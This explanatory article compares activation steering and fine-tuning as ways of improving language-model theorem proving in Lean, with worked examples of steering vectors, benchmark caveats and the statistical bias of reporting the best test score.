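# Steering hidden states or fine-tuning on proof data: two ways to improve a language model's reasoning

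## Background: hidden states, proof assistants and the two ways to change a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its output depends on its weights and its hidden states. The weights are billions of numbers that are learned in training and stay the same from one use to the next. The hidden states are intermediate numbers that the model computes for each text as it makes a prediction. Researchers can try to improve a trained model's reasoning by changing either. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, usually on worked examples. Steering keeps the weights and adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs.

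Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat steering and fine-tuning as ways of adapting a trained model, alongside prompting, which changes only the input. They observe that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

Formal theorem proving is one of the few areas with a fairly direct comparison of the two methods. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Lean-STaR*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, InternLM2-7B, on proofs with written reasoning before each step. Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, used the Lean-STaR data to make steering vectors for the same base model. Both experiments, like most others on the subject, use small models from 2023 and 2024. Systems in late 2026 are far stronger, so these pass rates are useful for comparing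 the two methods but don't show what current systems can prove.

### The hidden state and where each edit acts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token of the text, its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

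hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the earlier layers added. It can have from a few hundred numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the next token from those scores, appends it to the text and starts again.

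A steering edit adds a vector to the stream between two consecutive layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the edit comes after layer 20. For a given text, layers 1 to 20 compute what they would have without the edit. Layers 21 to 32 start from a different sum and process the added vector as if an earlier layer had put it there. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever enters the stream persists unless a later layer removes it, which is part of why a single addition can affect layers much further on.

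*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, works through the equations to show that changing the stream at one layer changes what every later layer contributes. The MLPs and the rescaling steps between layers are non-linear, and attention also draws on other tokens. An added vector therefore doesn't simply carry through to the output and shift the prediction by a known amount. The additive design doesn't guarantee that a vector standing for "reason in words first" will make a model do that, so the effect has to be tested by experiment.

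Fine-tuning changes the matrices that compute the layers' attention and MLP outputs. It is more flexible than adding a fixed steering vector, which is the same for every problem, because the effect of a changed matrix depends on the input. For example, a fine-tuned layer can respond one way to an algebra problem and another way to a proof by induction. Steering is easier to undo, since setting its strength to zero restores the original model exactly.

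### Lean, proof states and tactics

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the one in most of the experiments discussed here; Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are others. Users normally build a Lean proof out of tactics, which are commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. The following proof, with the names changed, comes from a university course by Tanimoto (2025), *Introduzione alla formalizzazione della matematica in Lean*:

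```lean
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (hA : A) (hAB : A → B) (hBC : B → C) : C := by
  apply hBC    -- the goal is now B
  apply hAB    -- the goal is now A
  exact hA     -- no goals remain
```

The first line states the theorem. A, B and C are propositions, and the hypotheses are that A holds (`hA`), A implies B (`hAB`), and B implies C (`hBC`). The goal is C. Applying `hBC` changes the goal to B, applying `hAB` changes it to A, and `hA` proves A. The hypotheses and remaining goals at each point make up the proof state. A step-by-step prover is a language model that receives this state as text and writes the next tactic.

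Most tactics do far more than these. The tactic `ring` proves algebraic identities, and `nlinarith` tries to prove an inequality by combining known ones. A short proof can therefore solve a substantial problem. The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never share a factor greater than 1. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) proved this in three tactics. All the mathematical insight is in the last one, where the model supplies the numbers −2 and 3 and Lean does the algebra. Multiplying the first expression by −2 and the second by 3, then adding the results, gives 1.

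This division of labour makes results easy to score. Lean either accepts a complete proof or rejects it, so no human or second model has to judge whether the argument holds. After each tactic, it also returns an error, a new proof state or confirmation that the proof is finished. Tests in ordinary language usually compare only the final answer with a stored one. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) note in *MathAdv* that a matching answer is a weak guarantee that the steps before it were sound.

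Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) examined the 488 theorems in the most widely used benchmark and found 16 that nobody could prove as written. In more than half of all the theorems, the formal statement differed from the informal one, and it was often easier. This flaw is tolerable when comparing steering with fine-tuning, because both methods are tested on the same statements. It matters more to anyone who reads a pass rate as a measure of olympiad skill.

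### Kinds of training and kinds of data

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the text of each training example more probable. For a step-by-step prover, each example pairs a proof state with the tactic that came next in a finished proof.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer weights. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. The rank, which is the number of columns in B, limits the changes that BA can represent. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA trains 65,536 at rank 8 and 262,144 at rank 32. Kirtania and Iyer compare steering with LoRA at these two ranks.

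In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a reward model that imitates human preferences. In theorem proving, Lean can provide the score, giving 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. Expert iteration is a simpler method with a similar effect. The model attempts many theorems, the experimenters fine-tune it on the proofs that Lean accepts, and then they repeat the process with the improved model. Lin and colleagues regard expert iteration as an offline form of reinforcement learning.

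Proof data is formal material that a checker has accepted, either whole proofs or pairs of state and tactic. A reasoning trace is working written in ordinary language, such as the steps before a numerical answer or a sentence or two before a tactic on what to try next. Lin and colleagues call such a note before a tactic a thought, and their training examples combine both kinds of material as triples of state, thought and tactic. Lean does not check the thoughts. In one of their proofs, a thought contains a plain arithmetical mistake, but the proof is still correct because `nlinarith` did the calculation. Kirtania and Iyer found the same thing in steered models. A correct proof is therefore not evidence that the reasoning written beside it is correct, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is helped by the content of a trace or only by the habit of writing one.

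### The benchmarks

The main test for provers is miniF2F, with 244 problems for validation and 244 for the final test. Experimenters can hold out the validation problems for choosing settings such as the layer and strength of a steering vector. Lin and colleagues count 20 IMO problems in the test half, 60 from two American school competitions (the AMC and the harder AIME), and 34 custom problems. The remaining 130, more than half, are formal versions of algebra and number theory problems from MATH, an ordinary-language benchmark. Most of these are much easier than an olympiad problem.

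With 244 problems, each theorem is worth 0.4 percentage points. If we treat the problems as a random sample of their kind, a pass rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing two models on the same theorems is more precise, but a lead of one or two points is still only about two to five theorems. The number of problems also varies, because the benchmark was first written in an older version of Lean and different groups have ported and repaired it differently. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) reports results on only 227 test problems and 229 validation problems, because the others did not work with its version of Lean.

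PutnamBench takes its problems from the William Lowell Putnam competition for North American undergraduates and is much harder. Kirtania and Iyer used 657 problems in Lean and 412 in Rocq. The 7-billion-parameter provers of 2024 solved fewer than ten of the Lean problems, so a gain on those problems may be just one more theorem proved.

Two further benchmarks pose problems in ordinary language and score the final answer, without a proof checker. GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, including 1,319 for testing. MATH has 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, including 5,000 for testing, and many papers use a subset of 500.

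### Search methods and the search budget

Experimenters usually give a prover more than one try at each theorem. Some models write a whole proof at once. For these, experimenters sample many proofs and count the theorem as proved if any of them passes. Pass@32 is the share of theorems proved within 32 samples. Step-by-step provers need a procedure for combining tactics, and two such procedures are common.

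Best-first search builds a tree whose nodes are proof states. It repeatedly picks the most promising state, has the model propose several tactics there, and runs each in Lean. Tactics that fail are discarded, and the others produce new states, which join the queue. The search usually scores a state by summing the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tactics leading to it. Log-probabilities are negative, so every step lowers the score and the search favours short proofs. For example, a state reached by two tactics of probability 0.5 each scores −1.39, so it is expanded after a state reached by one tactic of probability 0.3, which scores −1.20. Dividing each score by the length of the path reverses that order, and Xin and colleagues make this adjustment to reach longer proofs.

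In parallel sampling, the model starts from the theorem many times and writes one tactic after another, without building a search tree. If Lean rejects a tactic, the model samples a new one from the same state. Lin and colleagues turned to this method because best-first search worked badly for models that write thoughts, probably because the probability of a passage of prose is a poor sign of a good tactic. The choice of search method can change which model does better. Training on thoughts raised their model's pass rate from 29.5% to 32.8% under parallel sampling, but lowered it from 30.7% to 25.4% under best-first search with the model proposing its most probable tactics. Best-first search may well also work badly for models steered towards written reasoning.

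The search budget has three parts: the number of separate attempts at a theorem, the number of tactics the model proposes each time the search expands a state, and the maximum number of expansions in each attempt. Papers, including *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), use the same letters for different parts. Kirtania and Iyer later steered the prover from that paper.

| Source | Attempts | Tactics per expansion | Expansions |
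|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | N | S | T |
| Xin and colleagues | K | W | N |
| Wu and colleagues | P | S | K |
| Lin and colleagues | K | S | N |

Every budget below has the form attempts × tactics per expansion × expansions per attempt. For example, 2×32×600 means two attempts, each with up to 600 expansions of 32 tactics, or at most 38,400 tactics for one theorem. Kirtania and Iyer use this order for their best-first budgets but write their parallel sampling budget as 50×32×1, which matches the column order in Lin and colleagues' results. Here it becomes 32×1×50, meaning 32 attempts of at most 50 tactics each, tried one at a time.

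Provers with the same product can use different amounts of computation. A model that writes a thought before every tactic generates more text for the same product. Some provers also run a critic, a second model that scores proof states, and Xin and colleagues estimate that this doubles the number of model calls. Wu and colleagues' 2×32×600 covers one ordinary best-first attempt and one in which a critic picks the states, but this difference isn't visible in the product.

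The budget has a large effect on the score. With best-first search alone, Wu and colleagues' prover went from 47.3% of miniF2F-test at 1×32×600 to 59.4% at 256×32×600, with no change to the model. That is about 12 points, more than many provers gain from training, so a higher score after steering or fine-tuning is weak evidence that the method works unless the baseline used the same budget and search method.

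How much of the gain from fine-tuning can steering deliver on an equal budget, and with what drawbacks? A steering vector needs no training run and has a few thousand numbers, while even a small LoRA has hundreds of thousands or more. But somebody still has to choose where to add the vector and how strongly, and a vector that helps on one kind of problem may hurt on another.

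## How a steering vector is built and added

A steering vector is usually the difference between the average hidden state over prompts that have some feature and the average over prompts that lack it. Kirtania and Iyer chose written reasoning as the feature. For each model, they built a vector from prompts with and without a thought before the tactic, then added it to the model's hidden states while the model was proving new theorems.

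### From proof steps to a vector

The contrastive pairs came from 10,000 proof steps sampled at random from the Lean-STaR data, in which a language model wrote a thought for every step. Each step yielded one pair, made up of a plain prompt with only the formal material and the same prompt with the thought inserted. Both prompts share a theorem and a proof state, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel most of what is specific to the problem.

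The model then answered both prompts, and Kirtania and Iyer kept a pair only if both answers were valid tactics and the two tactics differed. Requiring different tactics removes the steps where the thought didn't change the answer. Requiring valid tactics presumably keeps the vector from capturing the difference between valid and invalid output. But it also removes every pair in which the model found a valid tactic only with the thought, and those are the cases where reasoning helped most. The filter doesn't check which tactic was better, so the resulting vector captures how the hidden state changes when a thought is present, whether or not the thought helped.

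For the remaining pairs they recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, after every layer. The candidate vector for a layer is the difference of means:

u = average activation over reasoning prompts − average activation over plain prompts

This requires only forward passes, so the method needs no training. It yields one candidate vector per layer, and the choice among them is based on experiments. Kirtania and Iyer describe the formula as subtracting the average over all samples, not just the plain ones. With equal numbers of each kind, that would halve the length of u without changing its direction, so doubling the strength would compensate.

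The activations are read at the last token because attention has by then brought in information from the whole prompt, and the model is about to write. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this choice on three chat models, with targets such as mentioning a given object, writing in a given style or refusing a request. They added the vector the same way each time and varied only the text and tokens that supplied the activations. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour. Their explanation is that activations give a more useful vector when the model is about to do something than when it has already done it.

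The theorem-proving vectors fall somewhere between these cases. The reasoning prompts already contain a thought, so the last token comes after the behaviour, but the model is also about to continue a proof that contains thoughts. A prompt that only asks for a thought might give a stronger vector.

### Two rules for adding the vector

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Kirtania and Iyer replace the hidden state v at a chosen layer with

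v′ = v + αu

where the strength α is a number fixed in advance. Every hidden state moves by the same amount in the same direction.

Their May 2025 workshop version follows a different rule, which comes from Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*. This rule first rescales u to length 1, then computes a separate coefficient for each hidden state:

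v′ = v + cu, with c = z̄ − v·u

The product v·u is the projection of v onto u, which measures how far v already extends in that direction. z̄ is the average projection over the reasoning prompts. After the edit, the new state's projection onto u is exactly z̄.

For example, suppose two reasoning prompts give the three-dimensional activations (2, 0, 1) and (4, 2, 1), and their plain counterparts give (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1). The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives u = (1, 1, 0). The third coordinate is the same in all four activations, so it is zero in u.

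Now take a new hidden state, v = (2, 1, 3). With α = 0.8, the fixed rule gives

(2, 1, 3) + 0.8 × (1, 1, 0) = (2.8, 1.8, 3)

For the projection rule, the unit vector is (1, 1, 0)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two reasoning activations have projections of 1.41 and 4.24, so z̄ = 2.83. The projection of v is 2.12, which makes c = 0.71. Adding 0.71 times the unit vector raises each of the first two coordinates by 0.5:

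(2, 1, 3) + 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2.5, 1.5, 3)

The rules can also push in opposite directions. A state of (5, 2, 0) has a projection of 4.95, well past the average. The fixed rule moves it further, to (5.8, 2.8, 0), while the projection rule gives c = −2.12 and moves it back to (3.5, 0.5, 0). The projection rule therefore can't overshoot the average, and it doesn't require choosing α. But it gives every state the same projection, which erases any differences between problems along u. The fixed rule preserves those differences, and its strength is easy to interpret because at α = 1 a state moves by exactly the average gap between the two kinds of prompt.

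Stolfo and colleagues designed the projection rule for instructions about format, such as answering in JSON. They built each vector from pairs of requests with and without the instruction, and added it at every token position because models tend to follow an instruction less closely as they write. Without the instruction in the prompt, the models met about 10% of the format requirements. Steering raised this to about 30%, compared with 60% to 90% when the prompt stated the instruction.

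### Is written reasoning a direction?

Both rules assume that a feature such as "reason in words" corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of hidden states, so that moving a hidden state along that direction strengthens the feature and changes little else. Kirtania and Iyer state this assumption and acknowledge that some features may not fit it.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known counterexample to the claim that each feature lies along a single line. That claim is one part of the linear representation hypothesis as the paper describes it; the other is that a hidden state is a sum of a small number of such features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the hidden states for the days of the week lie in order around a circle. By editing these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues showed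 that the models use them to compute, for example, which day falls a given number of days after another. A circle needs two coordinates, and no single vector can represent "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points the wrong way on the far side of the circle. Engels and colleagues add that the feature is still linear in a looser sense, because the circle lies in a plane.

Steering in a straight line across such a shape gives odd predictions. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved a hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another in 50 steps. When they followed a curve fitted through the seven averages, the model's predictions passed through the days in order. When they followed a straight line, the predictions jumped between days that aren't neighbours,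 and near the midpoint unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any day.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reply that the stretches of curve between the days carry little meaning either. When they moved an early hidden state around the circle at a steady rate, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted the state by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the state around the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a ring.

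This is less of a problem for a reasoning vector, because written reasoning is closer to an on/off feature than to a cycle, and a straight line is a reasonable way to get from one cluster of activations to another. The danger is in adding the vector too strongly. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, on artificial curved surfaces, straight-line steering fell further behind a curved method as either the curvature or the steering strength increased. Where the space is nearly flat, the straight and curved paths are almost the same, as *PersonaManifold* (2026) illustrates with vectors for different personas.

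It also takes little compute to check whether one direction fairly summarizes a set of pairs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed the same way as the average difference, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along that line. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that the individual differences in the six least steerable sets were scattered, some at right angles to the vector.

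In the three-dimensional example, the pair differences are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Their cosine similarities with u, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, are 0.71 and 0.95, so both agree fairly well with u. The same calculation on the pairs of proof prompts needs only the activations already saved, and it can be done before any proof search.

### What steering does to a proof

The visible effect of the edit is that the model writes comments in ordinary language before its tactics. Kirtania and Iyer show this with a miniF2F problem called mathd_algebra_156. Two numbers x and y satisfy x⁴ = 5x² − 6 and y⁴ = 5y² − 6, with x² < y², and the task is to prove that y² − x² = 1. Here are two steps of the steered proof, with the comments reworded and the inner tactics left out:

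```lean
-- factor the quartic in x into two quadratics
have hx : (x^2 - 2) * (x^2 - 3) = 0 := by ...
-- a product is zero only if one of its factors is
have hx2 : x^2 = 2 ∨ x^2 = 3 := by ...
```

The proof does the same for y, then checks the four combinations. Only x² = 2 and y² = 3 satisfies x² < y², and it gives the required difference.

The unsteered attempt follows the same plan as the steered proof, although Kirtania and Iyer describe it as brittle and poorly matched to the algebra. Both factor the two quartics, conclude that each square is 2 or 3, and work through the cases. They differ most clearly in how they get from the product to the two cases. The steered proof uses Lean's standard lemma that a product is zero only if one of its factors is, while the unsteered one splits on whether x² − 2 is zero and derives the other case by hand. The steered proof is tidier and easier to follow,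 but the model also found the key idea, the factorisation, without steering.

Steered proofs also used the `have` tactic more often across the benchmark. This tactic states and proves an intermediate result before going on, so the model was breaking its proofs into more explicit steps.

Some comments in the steered proofs are wrong. Kirtania and Iyer give the proof of mathd_algebra_313 as one that succeeds despite an incorrect comment. With one variable renamed, the task is to find the complex number w when v = wz, v = 1 + i and z = 2 − i. The steered proof first establishes that w = v/z by replacing v with wz and cancelling z, then puts in the numbers and gets the correct answer, 1/5 + (3/5)i. Kirtania and Iyer object that the cancellation comes too early, that it reduces the claim to w = w, and that the proof hasn't yet shown that z is not zero.

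Part of this objection is too harsh, since reducing the claim to w = w is a valid way to prove that w = v/z. The written reasoning does have a gap, because it omits the condition on z. The formal proof still works because the tactic can also use the value of z.

Since comments can be faulty while the tactics are right, it is unclear why steering helps. The model may use its own comment to pick a better tactic when the comment is good. Or the vector may change the choice of tactics directly, with the comments as a by-product. This second explanation is quite plausible because the filter kept only pairs where the thought came with a different tactic. Steering might also push the model towards the style of carefully annotated proofs, which tend to be well organised. Two example proofs aren't enough to settle this. A useful test would be to leave the vector on and prevent the model from writing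 comments. If the gain remained, the text of the comments would not be its source. Kirtania and Iyer leave the relation between comment quality and proof validity to future work.

They tested whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Under parallel sampling, InternLM2-7B had a pass rate of 21.4% with a random vector and 32.4% with the real steering vector, so the direction clearly matters. But a random vector is a weak baseline, and outperforming it doesn't show that the steering vector works by making the model reason.

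### Does steering recreate the effect of a good prompt?

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a steering vector puts the model into the hidden state that a better prompt would have produced. Their tasks were much simpler than theorem proving.

They started with a case where editing the hidden state changes what the model computes with. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed this bit in the hidden state but left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed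 to match. So the model was computing with the new value, not just being pushed towards a particular answer.

The researchers steered with function vectors, which are averages over the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The Qwen model's task was to turn verbs into the past tense, and the Llama model's was to translate from English to Spanish. Each prompt had ten worked examples and a query. In a shuffled copy of the prompt, the examples had the wrong answers, which made the task unclear. The researchers tried to restore the right answer to the query by editing the hidden state at the last token.

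As a reference, they replaced that token's hidden state with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. With this replacement, each model gave the right answer on all 64 of its test prompts. They scored the other edits by how much each one raised the log probability of the right answer relative to the alternative, as a share of the increase from the reference replacement.

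| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt state at every remaining layer (reference) | 100% | 100% |
| Correct-prompt state at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |

Inserting the state from the correct prompt had almost no effect, so the vector probably doesn't work by recreating that state. The vector worked only at a size far outside the normal range, 77 times the typical difference between the states from the two prompts in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

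Shih and colleagues also compared the vector with others of the same length. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had much effect. In Qwen, three other directions taken from prompts, including the vector for a different task, reached 61% to 67%, slightly better than the intended vector, while a random direction reached 18%. The random-vector control in the theorem-proving experiment is therefore weak evidence about mechanism. A vector of the same length for a different feature would be a stricter test.

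In another experiment, the vector was added at its usual layer and subtracted at a later one. Subtracting it soon after that layer removed the effect. The later layers therefore seem to depend on the added vector itself, because the effect should have survived if the early layers had used the vector to build a lasting representation of the task.

These results cover one task and one layer per model, both selected because steering worked well there. They also come from editing the hidden state at a single token. The natural representation of the task may be spread over several tokens or layers, and copying one hidden state would then miss most of it.

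That may explain why Stolfo and colleagues got results from much smaller edits. Their projection rule never moves a state past the average for prompts that contain the instruction, but it acts at every token, so small changes can influence the text at many points. A prover also writes many tokens for each tactic, so steering it might work the same way. With the fixed rule, α gives a first indication of how steering compares with prompting. A vector that helps at α near 1 moves the hidden state about as far as a written thought does on average, while one that needs α = 20 probably has an effect that no prompt would have.

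## Choosing the layer and the strength on held-out problems

The difference of means gives one candidate vector per layer but doesn't determine the steering strength. A prover with 32 layers has 32 candidates, and trying each at five strengths would make 160 steered models. Some would behave just like the original, some would write nonsense, and a few might prove more theorems. An experimenter has to run at least some of them on real problems to tell them apart, and how far readers can trust the final pass rate depends on which problems the experimenter used.

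### Too little and too much

With a very small α, the hidden state barely moves and the model mostly writes the same tactics as before. With a very large α, the added vector outweighs the information about the problem. Suppose u = (1, 1, 0), as in the earlier example, and two different problems have hidden states (2, 1, 3) and (5, 2, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.60. Adding 0.8u to both raises it to 0.74, and adding 100u raises it to 0.9997. Transformers rescale the hidden state before each attention and MLP part, so the later layers respond mainly to its direction. At α = 100, these layers receive practically the same input for both problems. Their outputs stay at an ordinary size and can't outweigh the added vector, so the prediction approaches the same distribution over tokens for every theorem.

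*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the limit of the next-token probabilities as α grows, and formulas for how α changes the probability of the target concept. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, saw the output distribution of Llama 2-7B-Chat converge in the same way when they scaled a single coordinate inside one attention head by factors from 10 to 100,000. The final distribution depended on which coordinate they scaled.

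The useful strengths lie in between, and a drop in text quality can help show when the strength is too high. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model when that model is prompted for the desired trait. For two of the three steering methods, the text was most probable near the best-performing strength. With the third method, this held for compassion, but for honesty the text became less probable as the strength rose. The experiment covered only those two traits, not reasoning.

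For a prover, a more direct check is the share of proposed tactics that Lean accepts. A run over 244 theorems produces thousands of tactics, so this share is much less noisy than the pass rate. It would quickly show when a strength has started to break the model's syntax. It wouldn't show whether the accepted tactics help complete a proof, so it can only rule out bad strengths.

### Finding a layer without a benchmark

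Kirtania and Iyer compared each layer's activations from prompts with and without written reasoning, using cosine similarity to find where the two differed most. They chose layers 22 and 25 in InternLM2 and layers 24 and 25 in Llemma, another 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

The rule's advantage is that it uses only activations the experimenter has already saved, so no benchmark theorem influences the choice. Its weakness is that a large difference between hidden states doesn't mean changing them at that layer will help. Every pair that passed the filter led to two different tactics, so the hidden states would have to diverge somewhere before the output even if the thought had not been useful. Late layers may stand out only because the model is about to write different words.

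Cosine similarity between averages also doesn't reflect how much the individual prompts vary. The discriminability index d′ compares the gap between two groups along the steering direction with the spread within them. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that d′ reliably identifies the best layer for steering, so it could replace much of an exhaustive sweep. d′ would be easy to compute for the proof prompts, to check whether it also points to layers 22 to 25.

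Kirtania and Iyer report a strength of α = 0.8, found "through validation experiments". Steering at this strength moves a hidden state at most 80% as far as a written thought does on average, which is well within the normal range.

The October 2025 version describes α as tuned on held-out data but doesn't name the problems. In the first version of the study, *Activation Steering in Neural Theorem Provers*, Kirtania (2025) steered at a single layer but didn't give its number. That version and the May version used the projection rule, which has no α to tune. The validation half of miniF2F is the obvious candidate for the held-out data, but the Lean-STaR data would also have worked. A reader can't check which data the experimenters used, how many strengths they tried, or how close the next-best ones came.

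### The layer-block test

Kirtania and Iyer also tested where in the network written reasoning matters most. They took InternLM2.5-StepProver, the stronger prover from Wu and colleagues, and replaced its hidden states across a whole block of layers with those recorded from reasoning prompts. The budget was 2×32×600.

| Layers replaced | Pass rate on miniF2F | Theorems out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–13 (early) | 49.5% | about 121 |
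| 14–24 (middle) | 50.8% | 124 |
| 25–30 (late) | 51.6% | 126 |

They conclude that the deepest layers have the most influence on proof writing, and that even the early layers bring a modest improvement. The highest and lowest scores differ by only about five theorems, which is too few to support either claim. Wu and colleagues report 50.7% ± 1.3% for the same prover without steering, on the test half and at the same nominal budget. The early block scores 1.2 points below that figure, the middle block matches it, and the late block scores 0.9 points above it.

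Some of this is chance, because the prover samples its tactics at random and a second run proves a slightly different set of theorems. If ±1.3 is the standard deviation between runs, the noise is normal and independent, and all three blocks are equally good, then the best and worst of the three scores would differ by 2.2 points on average, close to the observed difference of 2.1.

The experiment also differs from ordinary steering because it replaced hidden states instead of adding a vector to them, and it compared three blocks of 9, 11 and 6 layers. Even if one block had clearly done best, that would be weak evidence of which single layer is best for adding a vector.

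The experimenters almost certainly used the test half of the benchmark, because their scores are around 50% and StepProver scores 56.0% on the validation half at this budget. Using the test half is harmless if the only aim is to learn about the network, but it becomes a problem if anyone uses the result to choose layers and then reports a pass rate on the same theorems.

### How picking the best score creates a false gain

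Suppose an experimenter tries ten combinations of layer and strength on the test set and reports the best. Suppose also that steering does nothing, so that all ten have the same true pass rate p as the unsteered prover. The score of setting i is

sᵢ = p + eᵢ

where eᵢ is random noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten isn't, because the experimenter has picked the run with the luckiest noise. For k independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the largest exceeds the mean by σmₖ on average, where mₖ is the average maximum of k standard normal draws. For ten draws m is 1.54, so the expected false gain is 1.3 × 1.54 = 2.0 points, or about five theorems.

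| Settings tried | Average maximum, mₖ | Average false gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.0 points |
| 32 (one per layer) | 2.07 | 2.7 points |
| 160 (32 layers, five strengths) | 2.67 | 3.5 points |

The first few settings produce most of the inflation, which then grows slowly as more are added. The two-point inflation from a modest sweep of ten settings is as large as some of the gains that the steering study reports.

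Normality is a safe assumption because a pass rate averages over 244 theorems. Independence is reasonable when each setting gets a fresh run with its own random tactics. If the noise had a correlation of 0.5 between settings, for example because the runs shared random seeds, the false gain from ten settings would fall to 1.4 points. The assumption most likely to fail is that all settings are equally good. When one setting is several points better than the rest, it usually scores highest because of that advantage, and its score is inflated less.

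The calculation also leaves out variation between theorems, because run-to-run noise comes from the random tactics with the theorems held fixed. A setting may really suit these 244 theorems and do no better on others, and repeating the runs wouldn't reveal that. Picking the best score on the test set is therefore somewhat more misleading about how steering will do on new problems than the table suggests.

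A held-out set removes the bias. The experimenter runs all ten settings on the validation problems, then runs only the best one on the test problems. Wu and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.5 points for validation runs at this budget. If the true validation rate is 56.0% for every setting, the highest of the ten scores will average about 58.3%. That figure is inflated, but the experimenter doesn't need to report it. The luck that raised it doesn't affect the test run, where the chosen setting will score p on average, the same as the unsteered prover.

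Selecting on held-out problems can still yield the wrong setting because scores vary between runs. If one setting is truly a point better than another, it comes out ahead only 68% of the time with one validation run each, and 83% of the time with four. A single test run also has noise of 1.3 points in either direction, so the final comparison needs repeated runs too.

Wu and colleagues trained StepProver's critic partly on search results from the validation half of miniF2F, which complicates using those problems to choose settings. An experimenter could avoid this by choosing settings with best-first search alone, which doesn't use the critic. The contamination probably doesn't explain why StepProver does better on the validation half than on the test half. With best-first search alone at 1×32×600, it scores 55.4% on the validation half and 47.3% on the test half, a wider gap than with the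 critic.

Papers on steering commonly report the best score. Ye and colleagues, who compared places to read activations, searched a grid of layers and strengths for every vector and kept the highest success rate. They did not use the evaluation questions to make the vectors, but they did use them to choose the layer and strength. The success rates quoted earlier are therefore closer to upper limits than to what a user would get from settings fixed in advance. The comparison between them still holds, because the search covered the same grid for both and a difference of 28 points is far more than selection could produce.

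### Many vectors, one effect

If one layer and strength came out clearly ahead on held-out problems, it would be tempting to conclude that the vector there is the model's own representation of reasoning. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that good results can't establish this. For small edits, the change in the output scores is approximately

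change in output ≈ αJu

where the matrix J describes how the later layers respond to small changes in the hidden state. If some direction n has no effect on the output, so that Jn = 0, then u + n works exactly as well as u. Infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour.

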